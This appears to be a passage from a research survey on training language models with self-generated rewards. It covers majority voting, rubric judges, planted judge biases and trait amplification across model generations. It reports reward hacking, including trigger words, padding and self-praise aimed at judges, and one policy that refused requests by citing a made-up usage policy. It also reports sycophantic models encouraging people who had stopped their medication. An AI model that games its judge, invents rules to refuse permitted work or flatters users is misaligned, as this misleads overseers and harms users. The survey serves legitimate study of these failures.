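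Suppose training rewards reported success, and the model adds an irrelevant source to each of the 10 memos that had none. Reported success rises from 90% to 100%, while the share of adequate memos stays at 60%. This is drift, even though the model reports sincerely throughout. If the model had instead added suitable evidence to those memos, the share of adequate ones would have risen to 70%.

Introspection can thus reveal violations that the model recognises, such as a missing citation or an ignored instruction. It can also reveal uncertainty, including about the rubric if the model notices that the phrase has two meanings. To admit a violation, the model compares what it did with the rule as it understands it. To discover that it has misunderstood the rule, or that the rule is a poor guide to what the council wants, the model needs information about the council that this comparison does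 not supply.

The council could ask the model what it took "adequately supported" to mean. If the model answers that one cited source is enough, a council member can see the problem. The correction then comes from the council member, who has to know what evidence a forecast needs. If the member also believes that one source is enough, the model's honest answer will only reassure them.

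## Training experiments with a hidden answer key

In most of the experiments on critique and introspection, the models' judgements had no effect on the models themselves. To see what happens when they do, researchers train a model on problems with known answers, usually in mathematics, using a reward that the model generates itself. They use the answer key only to mark the model's answers during training, so they can compare the reward with the model's accuracy and see when drift starts.

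### Voting and confidence as rewards

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a typical procedure for majority voting. At each step, the current model answers 16 problems 32 times each. A program extracts the final answers and skips replies without a readable one. The most common answer to each problem becomes the label, and replies that match it are rewarded. After one update, the model votes on another set of problems.

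As a model writes, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Confidence rewards measure how concentrated these probabilities are, so they don't need a vote. He et al. compare four versions. "Probability" multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, while "trajectory-level entropy" averages their logarithms. "Token-level entropy" rewards the model for spreading its probability narrowly over the possible next tokens. "Self-certainty" rewards distance from a uniform distribution, in which every token would be equally likely.

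Voting works as a proxy if a model's attempts reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Confidence works if the model is more confident when it is right. With the key, researchers can measure label accuracy, the share of majority answers that are correct, and reward accuracy, the share of individual rewards that match what a perfect judge would give.

### Early gains

Gupta and Joshi report that an early experiment by Zuo and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The experiment used test-time training, in which the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers.

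Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on other problems and tested it on three held-out competitions. With two of the three training sets, majority voting did about as well as training with the answer key. With the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance achieved with the key. Voting's best accuracy was roughly double the original model's with all three sets.

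These gains are surprising because many of the labels were wrong. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier, 37% of the majority answers but 92% of the individual rewards were correct at the start. A small example shows how the two figures can differ. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 36, and the model answers 16 times. Two replies say 12, one says 36, and the other thirteen each give a different wrong answer. The label is 12, the most common answer, so the two replies that say 12 wrongly earn a point and the correct reply wrongly earns nothing. The other thirteen replies rightly earn nothing, so 13 of the 16 rewards, or 81%, are correct even though the label is wrong.

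When a problem's label is correct, all its rewards are correct. So if every problem has the same number of replies, an overall reward accuracy of 92% means that rewards on the problems with wrong labels are about 87% accurate on average.

However, accurate rewards don't fully explain the improvement. In the example, training still makes 12 more probable and 36 less probable, so the model gets worse at this problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how the model can still improve overall. Each update adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of problems and applies them to parameters that all the problems share. In the paper's measurements, less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answers to a problem came from that problem's own contribution.

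In the first batch of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the other problems in the batch pushed the model in a better direction. If 76 wrong labels push equally hard in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 9 (√76) times that of a single label, compared with 76 times if they all push in the same direction. The useful changes share a direction, so they grow faster than unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

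Wilson and colleagues tested this by calculating the update that each reward would produce from the same replies. They compared each update's direction with that of the answer-key update, using a cosine that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives their results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, corrected for the random choice of problems. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

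| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with the answer-key direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

To create the length-dependent errors, the researchers rejected the longest correct replies and accepted the shortest wrong ones. Training on every problem then pushed the model to write less, and with 31.4% of rewards wrong, the update pointed away from the answer-key direction. Random errors at the same rate as the first length-dependent set did not have this effect. The majority-vote update matched the answer-key direction within the margin of error on all five Qwen and Llama models the researchers tested.

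The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately and so predicts that the model ends with the answer that won its first vote. Wilson and colleagues qualified this by finding that training on some problems corrected answers to others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, then tested it on 66 hard problems outside the training set whose original majority answer was wrong. The majority answer became correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as new samples from an unchanged model would produce.

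Training with the answer key still did better. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, training with voting raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, and training with the key raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers started at 74.7% and rose to only 77.2% after training with voting, compared with 84.5% after training with the key. Training with voting had mostly taught the model to give, on the first attempt, the answer it already gave most often.

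The errors from successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction and built up somewhat faster than unrelated errors would. Twenty steps were too few to show whether this would eventually matter.

### Rise and fall

In longer runs on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. At the same time, its self-generated reward and its distance from the original model both jumped. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned a high reward because the reward measured agreement with the model's own majority vote. The model trained with the answer key kept improving slowly.

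This collapse is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' account. A preference for one final answer on every problem causes errors in the same direction, so larger batches do not cancel them out. Ding's model, described earlier, shows how such a preference can start small and spread through shared parameters.

He et al. looked for settings that would prevent the fall in accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority voting and the four confidence rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of replies and the penalty for moving away from the original model. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the answer key. But accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, reward accuracy fell from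 about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

The rewards failed in different ways, partly because their formulas differ. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token reply has a total probability of 0.35 and a 50-token reply only 0.005, so rewarding probability taught the model to write very short replies. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short replies but favors padding with predictable text. Adding 50 tokens, each with probability 0.99, to the 50-token reply raises its average log-probability from −0.105 to −0.058. The two entropy rewards therefore led to repetitive text. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

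Whether training collapsed also depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repetition can't explain the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and little more than once in the largest. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model's answers to those problems without much affecting its general behavior. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512.

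A more extreme test used 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model became confident in wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on two other competitions improved. Training on a small set with bad labels can therefore leave a model's general ability unharmed, but the model should not be trusted on the problems it trained on.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared more models and subjects. With majority voting, only the Qwen models specialised for mathematics kept improving, and they did so in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

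Even these tests used the answer key to select problems. Rahman and colleagues had removed every problem that the model solved in all 16 attempts or in none, so the model had solved each remaining problem at least once. A supervisor without a key could not select problems this way.

Rahman and colleagues then made majority voting work as a self-generated reward for Llama 3.2 3B by preparing the model differently. The best preparation was further training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by examples of worked reasoning that others had already checked and that reached correct final answers. Examples containing only the final solutions did not help under majority voting, even after the extra mathematical text. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the model's reasoning supports its answers.

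### Losses that an average conceals

Accuracy can also stay level while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2026) of test-time training with majority votes. Overall, its three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while the average accuracy of single answers held steady or rose.

These figures are compatible because an average depends on how often a model solves each problem. For example, suppose a model solves each of 22 problems in a set of 100 on one attempt in ten, and training makes it never solve them. Average accuracy falls by 2.2 points. If training also raises its success rate from 80% to 85% on 44 other problems, that adds 2.2 points and the average stays the same. Before training, more attempts or an outside judge could have found correct answers to those 22 problems,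 but afterwards the model gives no correct answers to reward.

An experimenter who reports only average accuracy could miss a fault that matters for later rounds of supervision. They would find it by measuring how many problems the model can solve when given many attempts, as well as when given one.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues found a more durable self-generated reward in Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Finding the expression can take a long search, but checking one only takes arithmetic. After writing a solution, the model was asked whether the solution was correct, and its answer became the reward.

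Reward accuracy dropped at about step 200 as the policy started to exploit its own verdicts. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. Both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base ended with higher accuracy than they did with the trajectory-level entropy reward. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model started above 60% and ended above 80%. It worked with either of two checking prompts, but its base model worked with only one.

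He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because it relies on the difference between finding and checking a solution. It isn't an external anchor in the sense used here, since the policy also produces the verdict. However, the question fixes the target number and arithmetic fixes the value of any expression, so a wrong expression stays wrong however often the policy produces it. With a majority vote, by contrast, a wrong answer becomes the standard once it is common enough.

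This is the best evidence here that a model can supervise itself without drifting, but it is limited to one puzzle and small models. The failure with one of the prompts shows that a model may check answers poorly even when they are easy to check in principle.

### Planting errors in the judge

In those experiments, the model's changing answers made it hard to tell what caused a failure. Other researchers start with an accurate judge and add known kinds of error, so they can directly compare the effects of random and exploitable errors.

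Policies can learn despite many random reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of problems. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the equation for random errors therefore predicts only slower learning. So the sign of J doesn't fully predict how a particular model will respond.

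Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums generated by a program, and compared the effects of random and systematic grading errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models stopped using the format and then learned normally. Gupta and Joshi report that models learned to answer in Chinese when the judge rejected correct answers in English.

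Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the judge accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every reply earned a reward by about step 50. Accuracy stopped rising because the rewards no longer distinguished good replies from better ones. The trigger word "python" was even more harmful, causing accuracy to collapse to 0.6%, as described earlier.

Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on how much more reward it brought. Suppose a model's ordinary replies are right 60% of the time, while replies that imitate computer code are almost always wrong. If the judge accepts every reply with "python" in it, the code-like replies earn 1 point and ordinary replies earn 0.6 on average, so training makes the code-like replies more common. If the judge accepts only half of the replies with "python", the code-like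 replies earn about 0.5, and training makes them less common. In the experiments, models did not exploit a trigger that worked half the time.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty judge with a perfect one (an oracle) at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the oracle every 10 steps meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the oracle every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. An accurate judge gives a policy no reason to drop a word like "Certainly" from a correct reply, so a habit learned from the faulty judge can persist through many accurate verdicts. If a council were training a model to write memos, using an oracle every second step would require experts to judge half of all the batches.

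Errors that nobody planted may do less harm than planted ones, or just as much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Language models used as judges have been easier to exploit, even when they could compare replies with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", and another in which five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Planted errors therefore resemble a real danger, but experiments that use them can't show how often an ordinary judge will have an error that a policy can find.

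### Gains from random rewards

Some of the favorable results may reflect the model more than its supervision. As Gupta and Joshi recount, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The theory for random errors predicts no consistent learning in this case, because J is zero.

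The improvement was much smaller or absent in other model families, and some of those models got worse. It also largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far one update may change a reply's probability. They argue that it can strengthen habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in a style that resembles computer code.
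- Wu and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Chen and colleagues argue that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the result. They find gains in some models outside the Qwen family and attribute the effect to the strength of the original model.

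Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The reconstruction test is good evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show how random rewards would bring out what the model remembered. Contamination and a strengthened habit could both contribute.

The dispute affects how far the early results for majority voting can be trusted. The rise from 12.9% to 40.2% involved the same model, and Gupta and Joshi list AIME 2024 among the benchmarks in doubt because of contamination. Without a comparison using random rewards, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from information in the votes. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the problem is widespread.

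Remembered answers can inflate a model's accuracy, but they don't explain the collapses, in which a model later gives the same answer to every problem. The comparison of update directions is also less vulnerable to this objection, because it didn't require the model to improve and Wilson and colleagues got the same result with two Llama models. Their 20-step runs used Qwen, however, and they acknowledge that Qwen models can benefit from uninformative rewards.

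### From mathematics problems to fuzzy tasks

Mathematics problems let researchers detect drift precisely, but they make some self-generated rewards look better than they would on fuzzy tasks. Rewards based on voting, for example, require a way to decide whether two answers are the same. A program can match the number 36 in two replies, but no two memos on road charges will be identical. He et al. describe methods that group replies by meaning, which could find the most common recommendation, but some judge would then have to decide which differences matter.

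Even when a question reduces to a choice between two options, wrong votes can do more harm than in mathematics. Suppose the council asks only whether to introduce the charge, and the better answer is yes. If 10 of 16 replies are "no", all ten wrong replies earn a point and the six correct ones earn nothing, so every reward is wrong. In the earlier example, a wrong label still left 81% of the rewards correct because the wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, whereas here all the wrong answers are the same.

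Errors on different questions are also more likely to be in the same direction. A model that overestimates the harm road charges do to shops may repeat that mistake in every memo on transport, just as a judge model that favors long answers will reward length on every topic. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where many questions involve the same misconception. Their mathematical results therefore support the optimistic case only for tasks on which a model's mistakes are mostly unrelated.

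Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that a creative writing task can have more than one good answer. A language model can judge the answers during training, but its scores are still proxies for quality. An experiment with one correct number per problem can't measure how such a judge handles reasonable disagreement, or whether the judge's instructions describe what people want.

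The hidden key also lets researchers see when training starts to go wrong, which a real supervisor could not do. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at peak performance, which they find using a small set of labelled problems. In a fuzzy task without trusted labels, the supervisor sees the self-generated reward, which was still rising when accuracy fell.

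## Training experiments without an answer key: judges, rubrics and successive generations

To train a model on tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice or writing policy memos, developers let another model judge the replies. To check whether the training worked, researchers then need a substitute for the answer key. They have used stronger judges, judges with different instructions, biases they planted themselves, and their own reading of the outputs. Each substitute can miss some kinds of drift.

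### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks "a good reply" into a list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge model reads the reply and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is the judge's verdict on it. A criterion can also describe something to avoid, such as unsafe advice.

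*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a rubric's criteria are added up, easy ones can make up for a hard one. Suppose the council's rubric gives 4 points for a sound traffic forecast and 1 point for each of six easier items, such as a summary or a list of the affected districts. A memo with a worthless forecast and all six easier items scores 6 out of 10, while a memo with a sound forecast and one easier item scores 5. If the model rarely produces a sound forecast, training will teach it the easier items first.

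How a rubric is written also affects how well the trained policy performs. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, when the training rubrics came from reference answers, and 32.0 when they did not. In another experiment they cite, incomplete rubrics lowered performance gradually, while rubrics with negated criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

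### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject they trained the model twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same replies. The panel's verdicts did not affect training.

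Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the replies actually met about 30% of the criteria, J would be about 0.63, and the equation for random errors would predict learning that is slower but still in the right direction.

Under the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the errors became systematic during training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The problem also affected larger policies. For those with 14 and 32 billion parameters,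 the share under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rising share of wrong credits does not by itself prove that the policy was getting better at fooling the judge. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 criteria in an early period and 60 in a later one, with 40 wrong each time. The wrong share rises from 40% to 67% only because correct credits fall from 60 to 20. However, two other measurements suggest that training had stopped helping. The score given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's levelled off, and the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

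Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model describe why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases and sort the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the reply met only some of them. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the reply never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different claim. For example, if the rubric required the council's memo to cover effects on shops and commuters, a judge would make the first mistake by giving credit to a memo that covered only shops.

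The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to write more of the kind of text that both judges tend to over-credit, without needing an unusual trick such as a magic word.

### A better judge with the same rubric

The strong judge applied the rubric fairly well, but the policy it trained may still have become worse. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's replies with the original model's. The panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

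The trained model's replies had become 2.8 times as long. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated it 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent. Training raised the share of "presence" criteria that the replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they did not change the rubric weights and train again.

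The gap between the reward and the intended target therefore has two sources. Let P be the judge's average score, T the average on the intended target, and R the average that a faultless judge would give with the same rubric. Then

P − T = (P − R) + (R − T)

The first bracket is judge error, and the second is the misstatement of the target. A better judge reduces only the first. In the four runs, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. By this measure, judge error caused 58% of the fall in medicine and 81% in science, and the rest of the fall remained under the strong judge. The split is rough because the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also made mistakes.

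A city council would need to respond differently to the two sources of error. If the judge credits a forecast that isn't in the memo, the council can pay for a better judge. But if the rubric gives points for twelve considerations and deducts none for a false one, a better judge will reward a long, inaccurate memo more consistently.

The figure of 78.4% needs some caution, because the judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply. In effect, they used a second rubric that penalised what the first one ignored. No doctors or patients compared the replies. The experiment does show that two reasonable descriptions of a good answer can lead judges to rank the same replies in opposite orders, and that training on one can make a model worse by the other. The fall in factual correctness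 is the best reason to think that the second description was closer to what people want, although a model judged factual correctness too.

The HealthBench score rose in the run with the strong judge, so it did not reveal the problem. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards responses for including something. An outside benchmark can therefore have the same omission as the training rubric, even when different people wrote the two.

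### Planting a preference in the judge

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by adding a known fault to the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

biased score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the reply has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. Wang and colleagues tried each one on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with Qwen3.5-27B giving both the ordinary score and the bonus.

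They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the biased score had diverged from the ordinary one and the feature had become common among high-scoring replies. Because the date depends on the thresholds for these two conditions, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent date. The table also gives an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps.

| Planted preference | Instruction following: first exploited (odds ratio) | HealthBench: first exploited (odds ratio) |
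|---|---|---|
| Specific words | step 116 (1.09) | step 91 (0.91) |
| Blessing phrases | never | step 68 (1.02) |
| Self-praise | step 478 (0.53) | step 460 (0.57) |
| Particular format | step 301 (0.86) | never |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor replies before the policy exploited it. For example, if 10% of good replies and 17.3% of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.111 and 0.209, giving a ratio of 0.53. The policy took longer to exploit features with a low ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that when good replies often contain a feature, ordinary training on quality makes the feature more common, and the policy then collects the bonus more often.

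The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs of one small model. The policy never exploited two of the preferences, but it might have done so with longer training, because the preferred features were rare in those tasks. How easily the model could produce a feature also mattered. When asked, Qwen3-4B could write self-praise 95% of the time but the required format only 66% of the time, and the format spread more slowly after the policy had found it.

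Exploiting the bonus made the models worse. From a starting HealthBench score of 42.8, training with the ordinary reward raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a test of following instructions, the self-praising instruction-following model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after ordinary training. But the same model did slightly better than the ordinarily trained one on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5), where a judge model compares replies in pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shares some of the preferences they had planted. If so, a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the worse model.

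### Training that also fools the stronger judge

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where it showed no increase in wrongly given credit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as its standard of quality, and the policies trained in that study learned to fool it.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B score replies from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then trained policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' replies to 1,000 new requests.

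Policies trained against judges that did not reason showed ordinary drift, with scores from the small judge continuing to rise while scores from GPT-OSS-120B began to fall. When the judges reasoned, both sets of scores became very high. GPT-OSS-120B gave much higher scores to a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge than to one trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning.

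When Liu and colleagues read the replies, they found that the trained Llama model had learned to refuse the request by citing a usage policy it had made up to fit, and then to add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. For example, a council that asked for a memo on road charges would receive a refusal citing a nonexistent rule against writing one. The judge's instructions already included a rule against replies designed to win high scores, because earlier trials had produced such replies.

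The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which is the default judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark and, like GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. On the benchmark's creative writing section, the policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, although it started as a much weaker model.

A researcher who took GPT-OSS-120B's score as T would have found no drift, as defined here, because both curves rose. The small judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so it probably learned that model's blind spots too, and a policy that exploited them in the small judge could also exploit them in GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues found that the small judges needed access to this reasoning to succeed. By making a small judge a close copy of GPT-OSS-120B, this access may also have made GPT-OSS-120B less useful as an independent check.

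Testing the judges beforehand did not predict the outcome. After training, judges with and without reasoning differed only slightly in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of replies. Those replies came from ordinary models that had not learned what the judge would reward.

### Models that imitate earlier models

Recursive supervision can also continue from one model to the next. If a model has a slight tendency and its outputs help train its successor, the tendency could grow with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They planted seven traits: mystical "bliss", misalignment (shown as reckless financial advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and contempt for humanity.

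Each run began with a model trained on a small set of examples of the trait. That model wrote new examples, the next model trained on them, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers to twelve questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait score rose at least 15 points above that first model's.

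Roe and colleagues used three training methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, each generation learned to reproduce its predecessor's answers to requests for advice.
- In document training, each generation learned from free-form texts by its predecessor, as a rough imitation of learning from web pages that models wrote.
- In preference training with DPO, each generation learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the initial model.

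In the first two methods, each generation normally started again from the initial model, so the trait could pass to the next generation only through the text. If the new model imitated the old one perfectly, it would have the same distribution of answers and the trait would stay at the same strength, but imperfect imitation would usually weaken it.

The results mostly fit this expectation. Supervised fine-tuning on 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle kept the bliss trait roughly constant, and in some runs the trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. Results were erratic with small datasets. The luck trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and later models from 30 or 40, but it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when the first model learned from 26.

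Document training produced 12 amplifications in 270 trials (4.4%): five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. Some of these could be noise, since a run counts if any cycle from the fourth onwards crosses the threshold. However, several cases recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate.

For supervised fine-tuning, Roe and colleagues repeated runs that had amplified the seeded trait. When they kept the first seeded model and changed only the later random choices, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again. When they also retrained the seeded model, only 1 of 170 did. The second result makes the effect look more fragile than it is, because retraining often failed to give the seeded model the trait, which left nothing to amplify. But even with the original seeded model, about three-quarters of the repeats did not amplify the trait.

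Rates also differed by trait. With the same seeded model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats and sycophancy in 5 of 40.

### The cost in coherence

When a trait did grow under imitation, the model's answers usually degenerated. One model in the luck experiment reached almost the maximum trait score by replying with little except lucky emojis. Models that became hopeless repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as partial protection, because people would notice such a model and not want to use it.

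This argument applies less well to sycophancy. The models that became more sycophantic fell into formulaic praise, but their replies still read fluently. They encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication or planned to replace surgery with essential oils. The loss of coherence protects people least here, because someone who enjoys the praise may not notice a fault in the reply.

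### Preference training that builds on itself

Only DPO made traits grow reliably, and only when each generation continued from the previous one's parameters. In this version, the bliss and luck traits grew over the cycles, reaching an extreme in some runs. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter and the most aggressive settings produced incoherent text.

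When every generation instead restarted from the initial model, the trait scores mostly stayed level. They rose only with both a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped rising after the second cycle.

The mathematics of DPO helps to explain the difference. Suppose the preferred replies come from the latest model M and the rejected ones from the initial model M₀. With unlimited data, the reward that best explains these choices is log[M(y)/M₀(y)], which is high for replies that have become more common since the start. Using the KL formula from the theory section, the best new policy is

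M_new(y) = M_ref(y) · [M(y)/M₀(y)]^(1/β) / Z

where M_ref is the model from which the cycle starts. If training continues from M, then M_ref = M, and the log of the ratio between the new model and the initial one grows by a factor of 1 + 1/β in each cycle, apart from a constant. The loop exaggerates whatever already distinguishes the latest model.

If training restarts from M₀, the factor is 1/β. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, so it is always above 1, and full optimisation would amplify traits even with restarts. They did not observe this amplification, probably because each cycle was one pass over at most a few hundred pairs, which moves a model only slightly from its starting point.

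Suppose the initial model gives superstitious advice 10% of the time, and each training cycle is short enough to multiply the odds of such advice by at most 2.25. The first cycle can raise the share to 20%. If later cycles continue from there, the share can rise to 36%, 56%, 74% and 86%. If each later cycle restarts from the initial model, the share cannot exceed 20%. On this account, restarting protects a model only while each cycle stays short.

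Roe and colleagues also ran document training without restarts and found no clear amplification, so continuing from the previous model's parameters was not enough on its own to make the trait grow. The trait grew when training both continued from the last model and pushed away from an older one. It also grew when the rejected replies came from the model two generations back, which is closer to how a developer might update a product.

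The training data for these experiments was built on the assumption that users always prefer the newest model, and nobody judged the replies. The results therefore show what would happen if users had this preference, but not whether they do.

Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for this kind of growth, because people may consistently prefer replies that agree with them. They did not test preference training on it, but the same formula shows when sycophancy would grow. Suppose that, when the user is wrong, every reply that agrees scores a on average and every reply that corrects the user scores c. One round of training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^((a − c)/β), so sycophancy grows if a is greater than c and shrinks if a is less than c.

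For example, suppose agreement starts at 30%, with a = 0.7, c = 0.6 and β = 0.1. One round of training raises it to 54%, and a second round from the updated model raises it to 76%. If the two scores were swapped, the first round would lower it to 14%. A small difference in how people or judges score the two kinds of reply can therefore have a large effect if training exploits it fully.

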